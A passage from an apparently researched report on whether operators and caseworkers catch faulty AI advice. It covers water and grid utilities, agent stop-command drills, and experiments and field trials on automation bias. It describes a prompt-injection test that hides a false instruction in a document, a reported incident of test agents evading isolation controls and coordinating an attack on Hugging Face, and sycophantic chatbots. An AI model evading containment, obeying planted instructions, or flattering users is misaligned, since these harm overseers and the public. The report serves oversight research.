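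The next step is to check the permit and safety limits. Disinfection depends on the disinfectant residual and how long the water is in contact with it, so engineers multiply the two. Suppose the product must be at least 30 today. The water spends 40 minutes in the tank at the present flow but only 32 minutes at the faster morning peak.

| At the recommended dose of 1.6 mg per litre | If the analyser is right | If the handheld kit is right |
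|---|---|---|
| Chlorine consumed (mg per litre) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Residual (mg per litre) | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Residual × 40 minutes, present flow | 44 | 28 |
| Residual × 32 minutes, morning peak | 35 | 22 |

The recommendation is safe if the analyser is right and breaches the limit at both flows if the kit is right.

The operator then estimates the dose independently. At the morning peak the plant needs a residual of 30 ÷ 32, or about 0.94. Adding the 0.9 that the water consumes gives a minimum dose of about 1.84. The present dose of 2.0 leaves a modest margin, and 1.6 is too low. Ideally the operator would do this before seeing the recommended figure, so that it does not influence the estimate.

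If the operator accepted the advice and it was wrong, the true chlorine residual would fall to 0.7, but the faulty analyser would show 1.1, as the software predicted. A low-chlorine alarm connected to that analyser would not sound. Laboratory tests for bacteria might take a day or more, and by then customers could have drunk the water. If the operator rejected good advice, a plant treating 20 million litres a day would use an extra 8 kilograms of chlorine daily until someone corrected the mistake. It might also form more chemical by-products, so refusing every reduction has drawbacks. But keeping the old dose for one morning is clearly the safer choice.

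The operator rejects the recommendation and records the time, both doses, both chlorine readings and the reason, "analyser reads 0.4 above handheld test". The operator also asks a technician to calibrate the analyser and pauses the software's dose advice until then, because further advice would rest on the same suspect reading. The audit trail that CISA and its partners describe includes timestamps and the AI system's inputs and outputs. Adding the operator's reason lets the utility check later whether the override was right. If the technician finds that the handheld kit was at fault, it was a false override.

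An explanation from the software might not have helped. It would probably have attributed the advice to the higher residual reading, which would have described the calculation accurately without revealing that the analyser was faulty. CISA and its partners encourage operators to ask for explanations but consider it an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology.

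A check like this might take 15 minutes, so operators could reasonably do it for one dose change per shift but could not keep up with one every ten minutes. A utility could allow small changes within a fixed range without the full check and require it only for larger ones.

Errors in a pump schedule can be easier to catch. Suppose a tank holds 4.5 million litres, and the utility must keep 2 million of them for firefighting. Software recommends stopping the pumps for six hours while electricity is expensive. It expects customers to draw 400,000 litres an hour, which would leave 2.1 million. If customers drew 10% more, the tank would fall below the reserve shortly before the six hours were up. But the level gauge would show a shortfall of 40,000 litres after the first hour, and the operator would still have more than four hours to restart the pumps.

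### Grid control rooms

Grid operators often have less time. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) how machine learning could give its control-room staff real-time recommendations so that they could decide faster and with better information. The paper does not show how often staff would notice a bad recommendation.

Control rooms do have a strong independent check, because they already run simulations of what would happen if a line or a power station failed. Suppose three identical lines share 900 megawatts equally, and each can safely carry 500. Software recommends taking one line out of service for repairs. The other two would carry 450 megawatts each, which looks acceptable. But if one of them then failed, the last line would have to carry all 900. An operator who simulated the proposal would see the problem before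 taking the line out of service. As with the chlorine analyser, though, a bad measurement could make both the AI and the simulation wrong if they shared it.

NERC also writes the mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, including the CIP cybersecurity standards. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post from a company that sells training, notes that the current CIP standards were not written for AI systems that learn or update frequently. It lists questions that a utility would have to settle itself, such as who approves a model and how to check its accuracy against the physics of the grid. A vendor's blog is weak evidence of how NERC would apply its rules. But updates still matter to reviewers, because an operator who has learned where one version of a model tends to go wrong may have to learn again after the next update.

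CISA and its partners are firmer about language models, which can make up plausible but false information. The agencies write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. That advice could still allow a chatbot that looks up a maintenance manual for an operator, as long as the operator does not rely on its answer for a safety decision.

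### Stopping an agent with several tasks pending

An operator who rejects a recommended chlorine dose has nothing else to stop, but an AI agent may have several tasks under way at once. Suppose a version of the leak-detection agent described earlier can act on its own. It has booked a repair crew, ordered parts, passed customer notification to a second program and scheduled a valve to close at 2 a.m. The distribution manager then learns that the leak is on another street. Closing the agent's window might leave the valve command in the queue, so the manager needs a stop command that reaches every task, including those the agent has passed to other software.

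Charlotte Water, the public utility in Charlotte, North Carolina, has an AI framework that involves its employees. Its director, Angela Charles, told the WEFTEC 2026 water-industry conference that employees worry about AI while utility leaders look for useful ways to apply it. In Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (November 2026), the columnist Gleb Tsipursky argues that the next test of the framework should be operational. Employees can help with such a test because they are likely to know which jobs are dangerous to interrupt, but their involvement alone cannot show that a stop command works.

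In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill for broadband companies that a water utility could adapt. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated changes to make, including a vendor notification and an account update that wait in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Staff then check independently, rather than trusting a green light on the dashboard, that the queued actions stopped, the agent's credentials no longer work, any tasks it delegated have ended and the logs recorded all of this.

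Tsipursky adds a second test. Staff hide an instruction, such as a false notice of a new security policy, in a document that the agent has to summarise. The agent passes if it treats the instruction as text and does not act on it. He also recommends giving the agent credentials that expire at a set time and making every delegated task inherit the same limits. These are proposals in an opinion column, and he reports no results from such a drill.

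Several agents together may be harder to stop than one. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends giving agents no access to critical systems until they have passed a "stand-down drill" as a team. The article cites an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got around the controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack. The incident shows that testing agents one at a time could miss what they do together. OpenAI said that these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the incident does not show how likely a utility's maintenance agent is to do the same.

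Stopping an agent also has to leave the equipment in a safe condition. If the agent has closed one valve and is about to open another, cancelling the second command could cut off a neighbourhood's water. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that utilities define a known good state and design AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations. For an agent, the utility would have to decide in advance which half-finished jobs to cancel, which to reverse and which to hand to a person to complete.

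Water utilities may get more specific advice. In *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector* (Water Online, September 2026), Dhanasekar and five co-authors announced a forthcoming guide to the safe, secure and responsible use of AI in the sector.

### Do operators catch faulty advice?

No published simulator or field study appears to have given water or power operators faulty AI advice and measured how often they reject it. It is therefore unknown how often these operators catch faulty advice or override sound advice. The closest figures are the acceptance rates that the Jacobs engineers report, which do not show whether the operators' decisions were right.

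The technology is still new to many utilities, which may partly explain the gap. Bordine cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives in utilities, oil and gas, and renewable energy. It found that 96% called AI a strategic focus, while 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages of using it.

Evidence from other jobs applies only partly to utility operators. An operator can check AI advice more easily than a call screener can, by testing the water, but may have to do so while handling a burst main and a dozen alarms. A utility could measure how well its own operators catch bad advice by inserting deliberate errors into AI recommendations in a training simulator. CISA and its partners already advise utilities to test AI software on equipment that is separate from the working plant, and utilities could use the same equipment to test the operators who review the software's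 advice.

### The Connecticut petition

Regulators may not know where utilities use AI. On 13 October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to investigate utilities' use of AI. According to the press release in Greenwich Free Press, *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*, the energy companies Avangrid and Eversource have said publicly that they use AI, but the extent of its use in the state's utilities is unclear. Keller (2026) reports in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* that the request covers electric, gas and water systems.

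Tong and Coleman want the regulator to make utilities report every AI system they use, its objectives, the level of human oversight, and the policies and procedures that govern it. They list eight areas:

- storm response
- customer systems
- asset management
- forecasts of energy load and water demand
- procurement of equipment
- operation and maintenance of the grid, power plants and water systems
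- outside vendors
- advanced meters

They also ask for a review of data security and past breaches, whether or not AI was involved.

The release mentions recent California wildfires that were ten times bigger than a utility's AI had forecast. It does not name the utility or explain what its staff did with the forecast, so the case is weak evidence on whether human review failed. A forecast that is too low can still lead to an error of omission if the utility relies on it and sends too few crews.

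A utility could answer the question about human oversight by saying that an operator approves every recommendation. The regulator would learn more by also asking how many recommendations operators received, how many they overrode, how many later proved wrong, and whether anyone had tested the stop command on any agents. No decision on the petition appears to have been reported yet.

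## Controlled experiments: do people notice wrong advice?

People often fail to notice wrong advice, even about work they know. In the experiment closest to local government, benefits caseworkers answered 38% of difficult questions correctly without help, but only 18.5% when a chatbot suggested a wrong answer. On the same questions, they rejected more than a quarter of the chatbot's correct suggestions. Other experiments suggest that people follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. These experiments all tested single recommendations or chatbot answers, not AI agents.

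### How the experiments work

Researchers give participants a series of cases to judge, such as whether a client can deduct a medical expense. As in a seeded error test, the researchers choose the advice participants see, so they know which advice is wrong. They also randomly assign some participants to get no advice, as a comparison group.

The comparison group matters because people also make mistakes without advice. If 70% of participants get a case wrong after seeing wrong advice, and 60% get it wrong without advice, the advice misled only about 10 in every 100 people. The other errors happened because the case was hard. An agency that seeds errors into its own queue without a comparison group can measure how often reviewers catch them, but it can't tell whether reviewers missed the rest because of the advice or because the cases were hard.

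What counts as wrong advice varies between studies. Some researchers use questions with a verified answer, so they can calculate how often people catch errors. Others use advice that conflicts with other evidence in the file or with the participant's first instinct, which shows what sways people but doesn't give a detection rate. Researchers can also test whether people give advice more weight when it comes from a machine, by presenting the same advice to some participants as an algorithm's and to others as a human expert's.

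### Advice that fits an existing belief

In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that research on AI in government should take cognitive biases seriously, along with the organisational problems that can follow. They tested two such biases, automation bias and selective adherence, in three experiments in the Netherlands.

In the first, 605 people read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some thought an algorithm had made the prediction, and others thought human experts had. Those who thought it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than the others.

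The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated the comparison and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Again, the source of the advice made no significant difference. But participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, appeared with both human and algorithmic advice.

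The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants. They also showed no extra deference to the algorithm and, this time, no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no data from civil servants before the scandal for comparison. Civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, or be more careful about how their answers look.

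The finding of no automation bias means only that participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gave the same advice. Following a misleading prediction from either source would not count as automation bias in this comparison, but it would still leave a city with a bad decision. The three experiments therefore give an agency little reason to expect its reviewers to catch a wrong score.

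Police officers also favoured advice that agreed with them. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether its recommendation matched the officer's intuitive professional judgement and whether it came with an explanation. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust.

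Selten and colleagues say that officers who keep to their own judgement may correct a faulty recommendation, but are less likely to correct their own mistakes when the recommendation is good. In the extreme case, an officer who follows advice only when it agrees with them will make the same yes-or-no decisions as an officer with no advice. Suppose such an officer is right in 70 cases out of 100 and the system is right in 90, with independent errors. The officer will override the system in 34 cases and be wrong in 27 of them.

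Explanations also did little to help in another policing study. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared text, visual and combined explanations among retired police officers and lay people. The combined version raised the retired officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions.

Discriminatory advice is especially hard to catch one case at a time. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. An audit of many decisions is more likely to find it.

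### Benefits caseworkers with a chatbot

The most useful figures for a public agency come from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme formerly called food stamps, but do not decide who is eligible. They averaged about four years' experience, and most also dealt with many other programmes.

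The researchers built a bank of 770 multiple-choice questions, based on errors that auditors had found in real SNAP cases, and had two experts confirm each answer. Every caseworker answered 45 questions. Thirty-one worked without advice, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. A language model wrote the suggestions, but the researchers controlled which questions came with a wrong one. Experts helped them pick the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible wrong one. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 53% to 100%, depending on the caseworker's group.

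| Questions | Accuracy with no advice | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| Answer does not depend on the client's circumstances | 50.6% | 79.7% | 20.2% |
| Answer depends on the client's circumstances | 33.1% | 67.8% | 6.9% |

The top row is the fairest comparison because it covers the same 35 questions throughout. Without advice, caseworkers got 62% of these questions wrong, and a wrong suggestion raised that to 81.5%. Wrong advice therefore cut the share of correct answers by about half, from 38% to 18.5%. These questions were harder than average, as caseworkers without advice scored 49% across the whole test.

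Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which at least 75% of unaided caseworkers got right. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these questions by about two-thirds, although the exact size of the drop is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy. Wrong suggestions did less harm on hard questions because few caseworkers answered those correctly without help. Good advice helped most on the hard questions, raising accuracy from 22% to 68%.

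The bottom row is relevant to the argument that a human reviewer protects people whose situation is unusual. In one question, the answer depended on the client's age and disability status, so a caseworker had to notice those details and apply the rule correctly. On questions of this kind, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion were right only about 7% of the time. Each test contained just four such questions, but the result does not support the idea that people will notice exceptions the AI gets wrong.

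Each question had one right answer, so rejecting a correct suggestion was always a mistake, or false override. The false override rate on the 35 questions was about 27%. The detection rate for wrong suggestions was at least 18.5%. This is a minimum because a caseworker could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong option.

If *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the caseworkers' expected accuracy on these questions is

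0.729 × (1 − *e*) + 0.185 × *e*

With one suggestion in five wrong, this comes to 62%, compared with the 38% participants scored alone and the 80% they would have scored by copying every suggestion. They would have beaten the chatbot only if it had been wrong on more than about 59% of the questions. If it had been wrong on more than about 64%, they would have done better with no advice.

This calculation assumes that caseworkers treat suggestions the same way however often the chatbot is wrong. The experiment by Gosciak and colleagues offers some support for this. It found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots, and the correlation between a chatbot's actual accuracy and the accuracy caseworkers perceived was only 0.04. Caseworkers did not learn during the test whether their answers were right, so they had little except their own knowledge to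 judge the chatbot by.

Across all 45 questions, caseworkers' average score rose from 49% without advice to 57% with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) and to 73% with chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate. With chatbots that were 96% to 100% accurate, caseworkers still scored only 76%, and on hard questions they scored 65% even when every suggestion was correct. Gosciak and colleagues call this leveling off the "AI underreliance plateau". They consider unused correct advice a larger problem than wrong advice, given how much chatbots may improve.

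An agency should be careful about concluding that its caseworkers should simply copy the chatbot. The test questions included the relevant facts, but a real caseworker has to get those from the client. The developer's own chatbot also scored 85% on a set of multiple-choice questions but 76% on open-ended versions of them. The researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools, so the test measured what caseworkers could judge from memory. Caseworkers with the policy manual open might catch more errors, if they had time to read it.

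Inattention does not seem to explain the results. About 37% of participants failed a deliberately difficult attention check, but those who passed did almost as badly when given wrong suggestions, getting 20.6% right.

Digital Government Hub's summary of the trial, *Helping the Helpers*, gives an average accuracy gain of 40%, which appears to be a relative figure. The paper's gain is 21 percentage points on a base of 49%, or about 44% more correct answers. Another summary, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, was published by the chatbot's developer. It emphasises the benefit to newer staff, but in the paper, years of experience had only a weak relationship with accuracy.

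### Checking a language model's answers

The caseworkers saw a suggestion and could only accept or reject it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let people question the model or look things up, but this did not reliably help.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered questions meant to be difficult without specialist knowledge. The language model, a version of GPT-4, was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. They estimated the probability of each of two answers before and after chatting with the model. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall.

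Both can be true partly because the model is right more often than it is wrong. If it is right three times out of four, a drop of 3 percentage points in people's accuracy when it is right cancels out a gain of 9 points when it is wrong.

In the second study, participants read long answers from the model and could research them online. One group also had guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. People may have searched for material that supported the model's answer, as confirmation bias would predict.

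This is a problem for any policy that counts time spent checking as proof of a good check. It also shows why the handheld chlorine test in the earlier example is so valuable: it gives the same reading whatever the software recommended. A web search that starts from the software's claim may mostly turn up reasons to believe it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have had longer conversations mostly on hard questions, so the conversations didn't necessarily cause the wrong answers. But the result doesn't fit the idea that participants succeeded by cross-examining the model.

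Their success could come from a simpler strategy of answering the questions they know and accepting the model's advice on the rest. A person who knows 20 answers out of 100 and accepts the advice of a 75% accurate model on the other 80 should get 80 right. That is five points better than the model alone, but the person hasn't caught any mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer. If a later model also gets those 20 right, the advantage disappears.

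Self-confidence is a poor guide to who will catch mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people used a chatbot to search for information. Those who trusted the chatbot more did better when its answer was correct and worse when it was wrong. People who said they were familiar with the subject also did worse when the chatbot was wrong. An office that picked reviewers by asking who felt most familiar with the topic might therefore choose people who are more likely to miss mistakes.

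A chatbot can also adapt its answer to the person asking, which a risk score does not do. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two chatbots that differed in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The less sycophantic one changed more of the participants' wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. If an inspector asks a sycophantic chatbot to confirm that a permit is in order, the chatbot may agree because the inspector expressed that belief. Selective adherence would then be hard to see in the records, since the inspector and the chatbot would agree.

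### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise them, people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but usually did better than either alone when the people were better.

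A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can more often tell which advice to ignore. Reviewers who are weaker than the system lack that knowledge, and many of their overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. This is a problem for the usual policy of having staff review recommendations, because agencies tend to buy a system where they expect it to outperform their staff.

The meta-analysis uses a strict standard, comparing people assisted by AI with the better of the person or the AI working alone. Caseworkers who had a chatbot that was 80% to 93% accurate scored 73%, compared with 49% for those without advice. By that standard this is a loss, because the caseworkers did worse than the chatbot, but their clients would still get better advice than they would from unaided staff. The strict comparison matters most to an agency that could let the system decide alone. The comparison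 with unaided staff is more relevant where the law requires a human decision.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in tasks where people made decisions and gains in tasks where they created content. Screening a report of child abuse would fall in the first group and drafting an ordinance in the second. The gains don't show that officials are good at reviewing AI-drafted ordinances. A city manager may write a better draft with a chatbot's help and still miss an invented requirement in it, because finding that mistake is a separate task.

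The average loss may not apply to newer systems. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect, and all the studies in the review predate the language models that agencies now use. The caseworker experiment is more recent and shows the same pattern, but it is only one experiment.

### Why the results differ

Whether people notice wrong advice depends largely on whether checking an answer is quicker than working it out. A clerk can compare a licence plate with a photograph in seconds, but a caseworker checking a deduction has to find the rule and apply it, which is most of the work of answering the question. If checking takes as long as the task itself, reviewers can save time only by checking less. The caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so the advice neither saved them time nor led them to spend more time checking.

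Good advice helps most on hard questions, while wrong advice can do the most harm on easy ones. AI systems do not necessarily fail on the cases that people find hard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", because the same system may do well at a difficult task and fail at a simpler one. A caseworker who accepts every suggestion about a familiar rule and questions only the complicated ones could therefore miss the errors they were best able to catch.

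Errors are also far more common in most experiments than an agency would accept in a working system. Wrong suggestions made up as much as 47% of what a caseworker saw, and the model in the confirmation-bias study was wrong a quarter of the time. Researchers need frequent errors because, at a 1% error rate, a caseworker answering 45 questions would usually see none. Reviewers who go weeks without seeing an error may become less watchful, and if so, the experiments overstate how often people catch errors at work. The caseworker experiment found no clear sign that people adjusted to the error rate, but it covered only a single test rather than months of work.

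Years of service seem to matter less than having information the system lacks. Experience barely predicted the caseworkers' accuracy, and the retired police officers did not decide better when an explanation raised their trust. But the meta-analysis found gains where people were better than the AI, and the reanalysis of the Bowman experiment suggests that useful private knowledge led to its good result. These findings favour having recommendations reviewed by the employee who has visited the site or spoken to the family, even if a more senior colleague has reviewed more files.

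There is less evidence on incentives. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research that linked complex tasks and time pressure to more over-reliance, and found that accountability to other people reduced automation bias. Recchia and colleagues included payment for good answers in their first study partly because little was known about its effect on this kind of task. In a real office, incentives may discourage staff from correcting wrong advice. A screener who overrides a high score may have to defend that choice if a child is later hurt, while one who follows the score can point to it. Managers can add to this pressure, as some did in the Polish job centres by discouraging overrides.

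### Workload, accountability and habit

A laboratory can't reproduce the workload of a public office. The caseworkers answered 45 questions in one assessment, with nobody waiting on the phone and no other cases to finish. Under real pressure they might check less, but they might also do better than in the experiment because they could call a client, open the manual or ask a colleague. Which effect would be larger is unclear and probably varies by office.

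Participants in these experiments were also less accountable than officials are. When a participant chose the wrong answer, no family lost its food assistance and no supervisor asked why. A named official who has to explain a decision to a resident may take more care, or may stay close to the recommendation because that is easier to defend. People who know they are in a study of AI advice may also be more suspicious of it than they would be in their normal work.

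Most experiments are too short for habits to form. Caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot more often so far were more likely to agree with its next suggestion. They may have been forming a habit, but it is equally possible that some people are more agreeable from the start. Following the same reviewers through months of real decisions would help distinguish these explanations, and trials in working agencies come closer to that than a 45-question test does.

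None of these experiments asked anyone to approve an agent's work. A comparable test would put an error into an early step, such as looking up the wrong pipe record in the leak-detection example, and leave the finished work order looking normal. Half the managers would see only the order, and the other half would also see the record lookup. Researchers would count how many in each group found the error before approving the repair, and how many mistakenly held up a correct order.

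## Trials inside local agencies: does advice improve decisions?

Algorithmic advice can improve an agency's decisions even when staff do not follow it closely. In a randomised trial in Colorado, child-protection staff could see a risk score for some of the children reported to them. Those children had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries than the others, although staff did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. In Boston, restaurant inspectors received lists that predicted violations much better than the inspectors did, but they often chose other restaurants and lost part of the benefit. These officials were deciding real cases with their usual workload, unlike participants in laboratory experiments.

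### A risk score in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report on a trial in an unnamed county, one of the largest in Colorado. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Each weekday morning, teams of about six social workers discussed the new reports. One member looked up the family's history while another took notes, and the whole team had to agree on whether to send an investigator. Teams sent an investigator in about 30% of cases.

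For a randomly chosen group of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. As in Allegheny County, the score predicted removal from home within two years. The predicted probability ranged from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20. The software calculated the score from past records, mostly of the household's earlier contact with child protection, and did not use what the caller had just reported. Staff could look up nearly all the same records themselves. They did not have to consult the score, and unlike in Allegheny County, it came with no default decision. The teams mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

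Families stayed in the same group throughout the trial. When someone reported a family again, the team saw a score only if the family was in the group with scores. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups of children over many months.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records for the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year. Children averaged 0.21 injury visits without the score and 0.15 with it, or six fewer visits per 100 children. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is consistent with a fall of about 6% to 51%. The researchers also built an index of harm from injuries and other visits that can indicate abuse or neglect. The share of children in the worst 1% on this index was 1.6% without the score and 0.5% with it, a difference of about 20 children. The tool cost $250,000 to develop and $15,000 a year to maintain.

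Visits for cancer and Covid, which should not depend on screening decisions, did not change, so it is less likely that families had begun to avoid hospitals. But explicit diagnoses of maltreatment were rare and showed no clear change. The researchers had not planned to limit the hospital analysis to the first year, although they found similar results when they included everyone. The trial was part of a wider research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team built the tool, so a replication by independent researchers would be valuable.

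### How outcomes improved without closer adherence

Teams with the score investigated about the same share of families as teams without it, and they did not shift their investigations towards children with high scores. In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported that investigations matched the scores slightly less closely when teams could see them. They traced that result to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool, and they left those children out of the January 2025 version.

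Seeing the score seems to have changed which families the teams chose among those with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the teams could see the score, compared with 6% when they could not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. The pattern was most striking at a score of 20, where uninvestigated children went on to suffer far more harm than average without the tool but much less with it, even though the teams declined to investigate just as many of them. This estimate is also uncertain (p = 0.07).

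Grimon and Mills think that the score summarised the family's history, so staff could pay more attention to what it left out. A team that sees a score of 17 knows that the family probably has a long record, and can concentrate on whether today's call describes something new. The meeting notes offer some support for this explanation. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 percentage points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complex cases, including those where staff expressed uncertainty in the notes.

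The word counts are weak evidence for this explanation. The researchers registered the trial before they knew they would get the notes, and they chose the word groups after two standard methods of text analysis had found no pattern. The length of meetings did not change significantly. The researchers also can't rule out that any score, high or low, would have helped just by reminding staff to consider the family's history.

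The score may have reduced one racial disparity. When teams didn't have the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with below-median scores, but the rates were similar when teams had it. However, the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

The researchers estimated what would have happened if the county had let the algorithm decide, investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They could not test this directly, because state law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that no child would have come to extra harm by losing an investigation that staff had ordered. Even so, staff who had the score appeared to do slightly better than the algorithm alone,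 though the difference could be due to chance. An automatic investigation for every score of 20 would have increased the number of investigations by a fifth but probably prevented little further harm, because teams with the score were already finding most of the children in danger.

### Northampton County: more help for the highest scores

In a second trial, a risk score did affect which children received the most intervention. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny. The supervisors received the score alongside the standard case records.

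Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk but changed little for other children. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

Northampton's supervisors therefore seem to have acted on high scores, unlike the Colorado teams. They were also making a different decision, about how much attention a case needed, and may have based it on more than one morning's discussion.

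A fall in later reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than a fall in injuries. A problem is counted only if someone notices and reports it, and moving a child to a foster home changes which adults are likely to notice. Removal is also a serious intervention, and fewer later reports do not show that every additional removal was justified.

### What caseworkers said when they saw the score

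In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, to analyse what caseworkers said to one another while deciding on 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had only recently introduced its tool, which also gave scores from 1 to 20.

These recordings come from a randomised trial in Douglas County by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, separate from both trials above, which Grimon and Mills describe as a concurrent evaluation of a similar tool. That trial randomised the teams each day, so a family reported twice might have a score the first time and not the second.

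Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to blame the tool, saying that it gave too much weight to old records and particular risk factors and did not account for context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which caseworkers changed their decision in response to a high score, but they found no resistance to the tool on principle.

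Some of this looks like selective adherence, since the caseworkers discounted scores that contradicted their own judgment. Their objection may still have been right in many cases, because a family's record doesn't always indicate how serious a new complaint is. The transcripts show how caseworkers justified ignoring a score, but not whether the child would have been safer if they had followed it.

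Only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see a score, so the two changed decisions are not a rate of 2 in 207. Counting changes of mind may also miss part of a score's influence. If a score prompts a team to ask about custody early in the discussion, the team may reach a different decision than it otherwise would have, without ever changing its mind. Grimon and Mills propose this kind of effect. A simpler reading is that scores made little difference in Douglas County. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that discounting of the scores helps explain the modest effects in the wider trial there.

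### Boston's restaurant inspectors

City inspectors find out whether a restaurant has violations soon after they visit, so they do not have to predict events two years away. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a pilot in a city inspections department that tested whether algorithms could choose restaurants to inspect better than inspectors do. An earlier paper on the pilot, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), identifies the city as Boston. Most of the detailed figures below come from a later preliminary draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*.

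Boston had 20 to 30 inspectors, who were supposed to visit every restaurant twice a year but managed this for only 40% of them. They scored each violation at one, two or five points according to its severity. During eight weeks in February and March 2016, the city compared three ways of choosing where to go:

- Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their own area in the order they intended to visit them.
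- A "data-poor" algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of violations in past inspections.
- A "data-rich" algorithm used past inspections together with reviews, ratings and business details from Yelp, the consumer review site. It was a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and had been among the winners of a public contest.

The city mixed the top choices from all three rankings into a single list in random order and asked each inspector to work down it. Inspectors knew that the city's data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but not which ones they were or that an algorithm had picked them.

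The table covers restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share visited | Average violation points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Data-poor algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Data-rich algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one method | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

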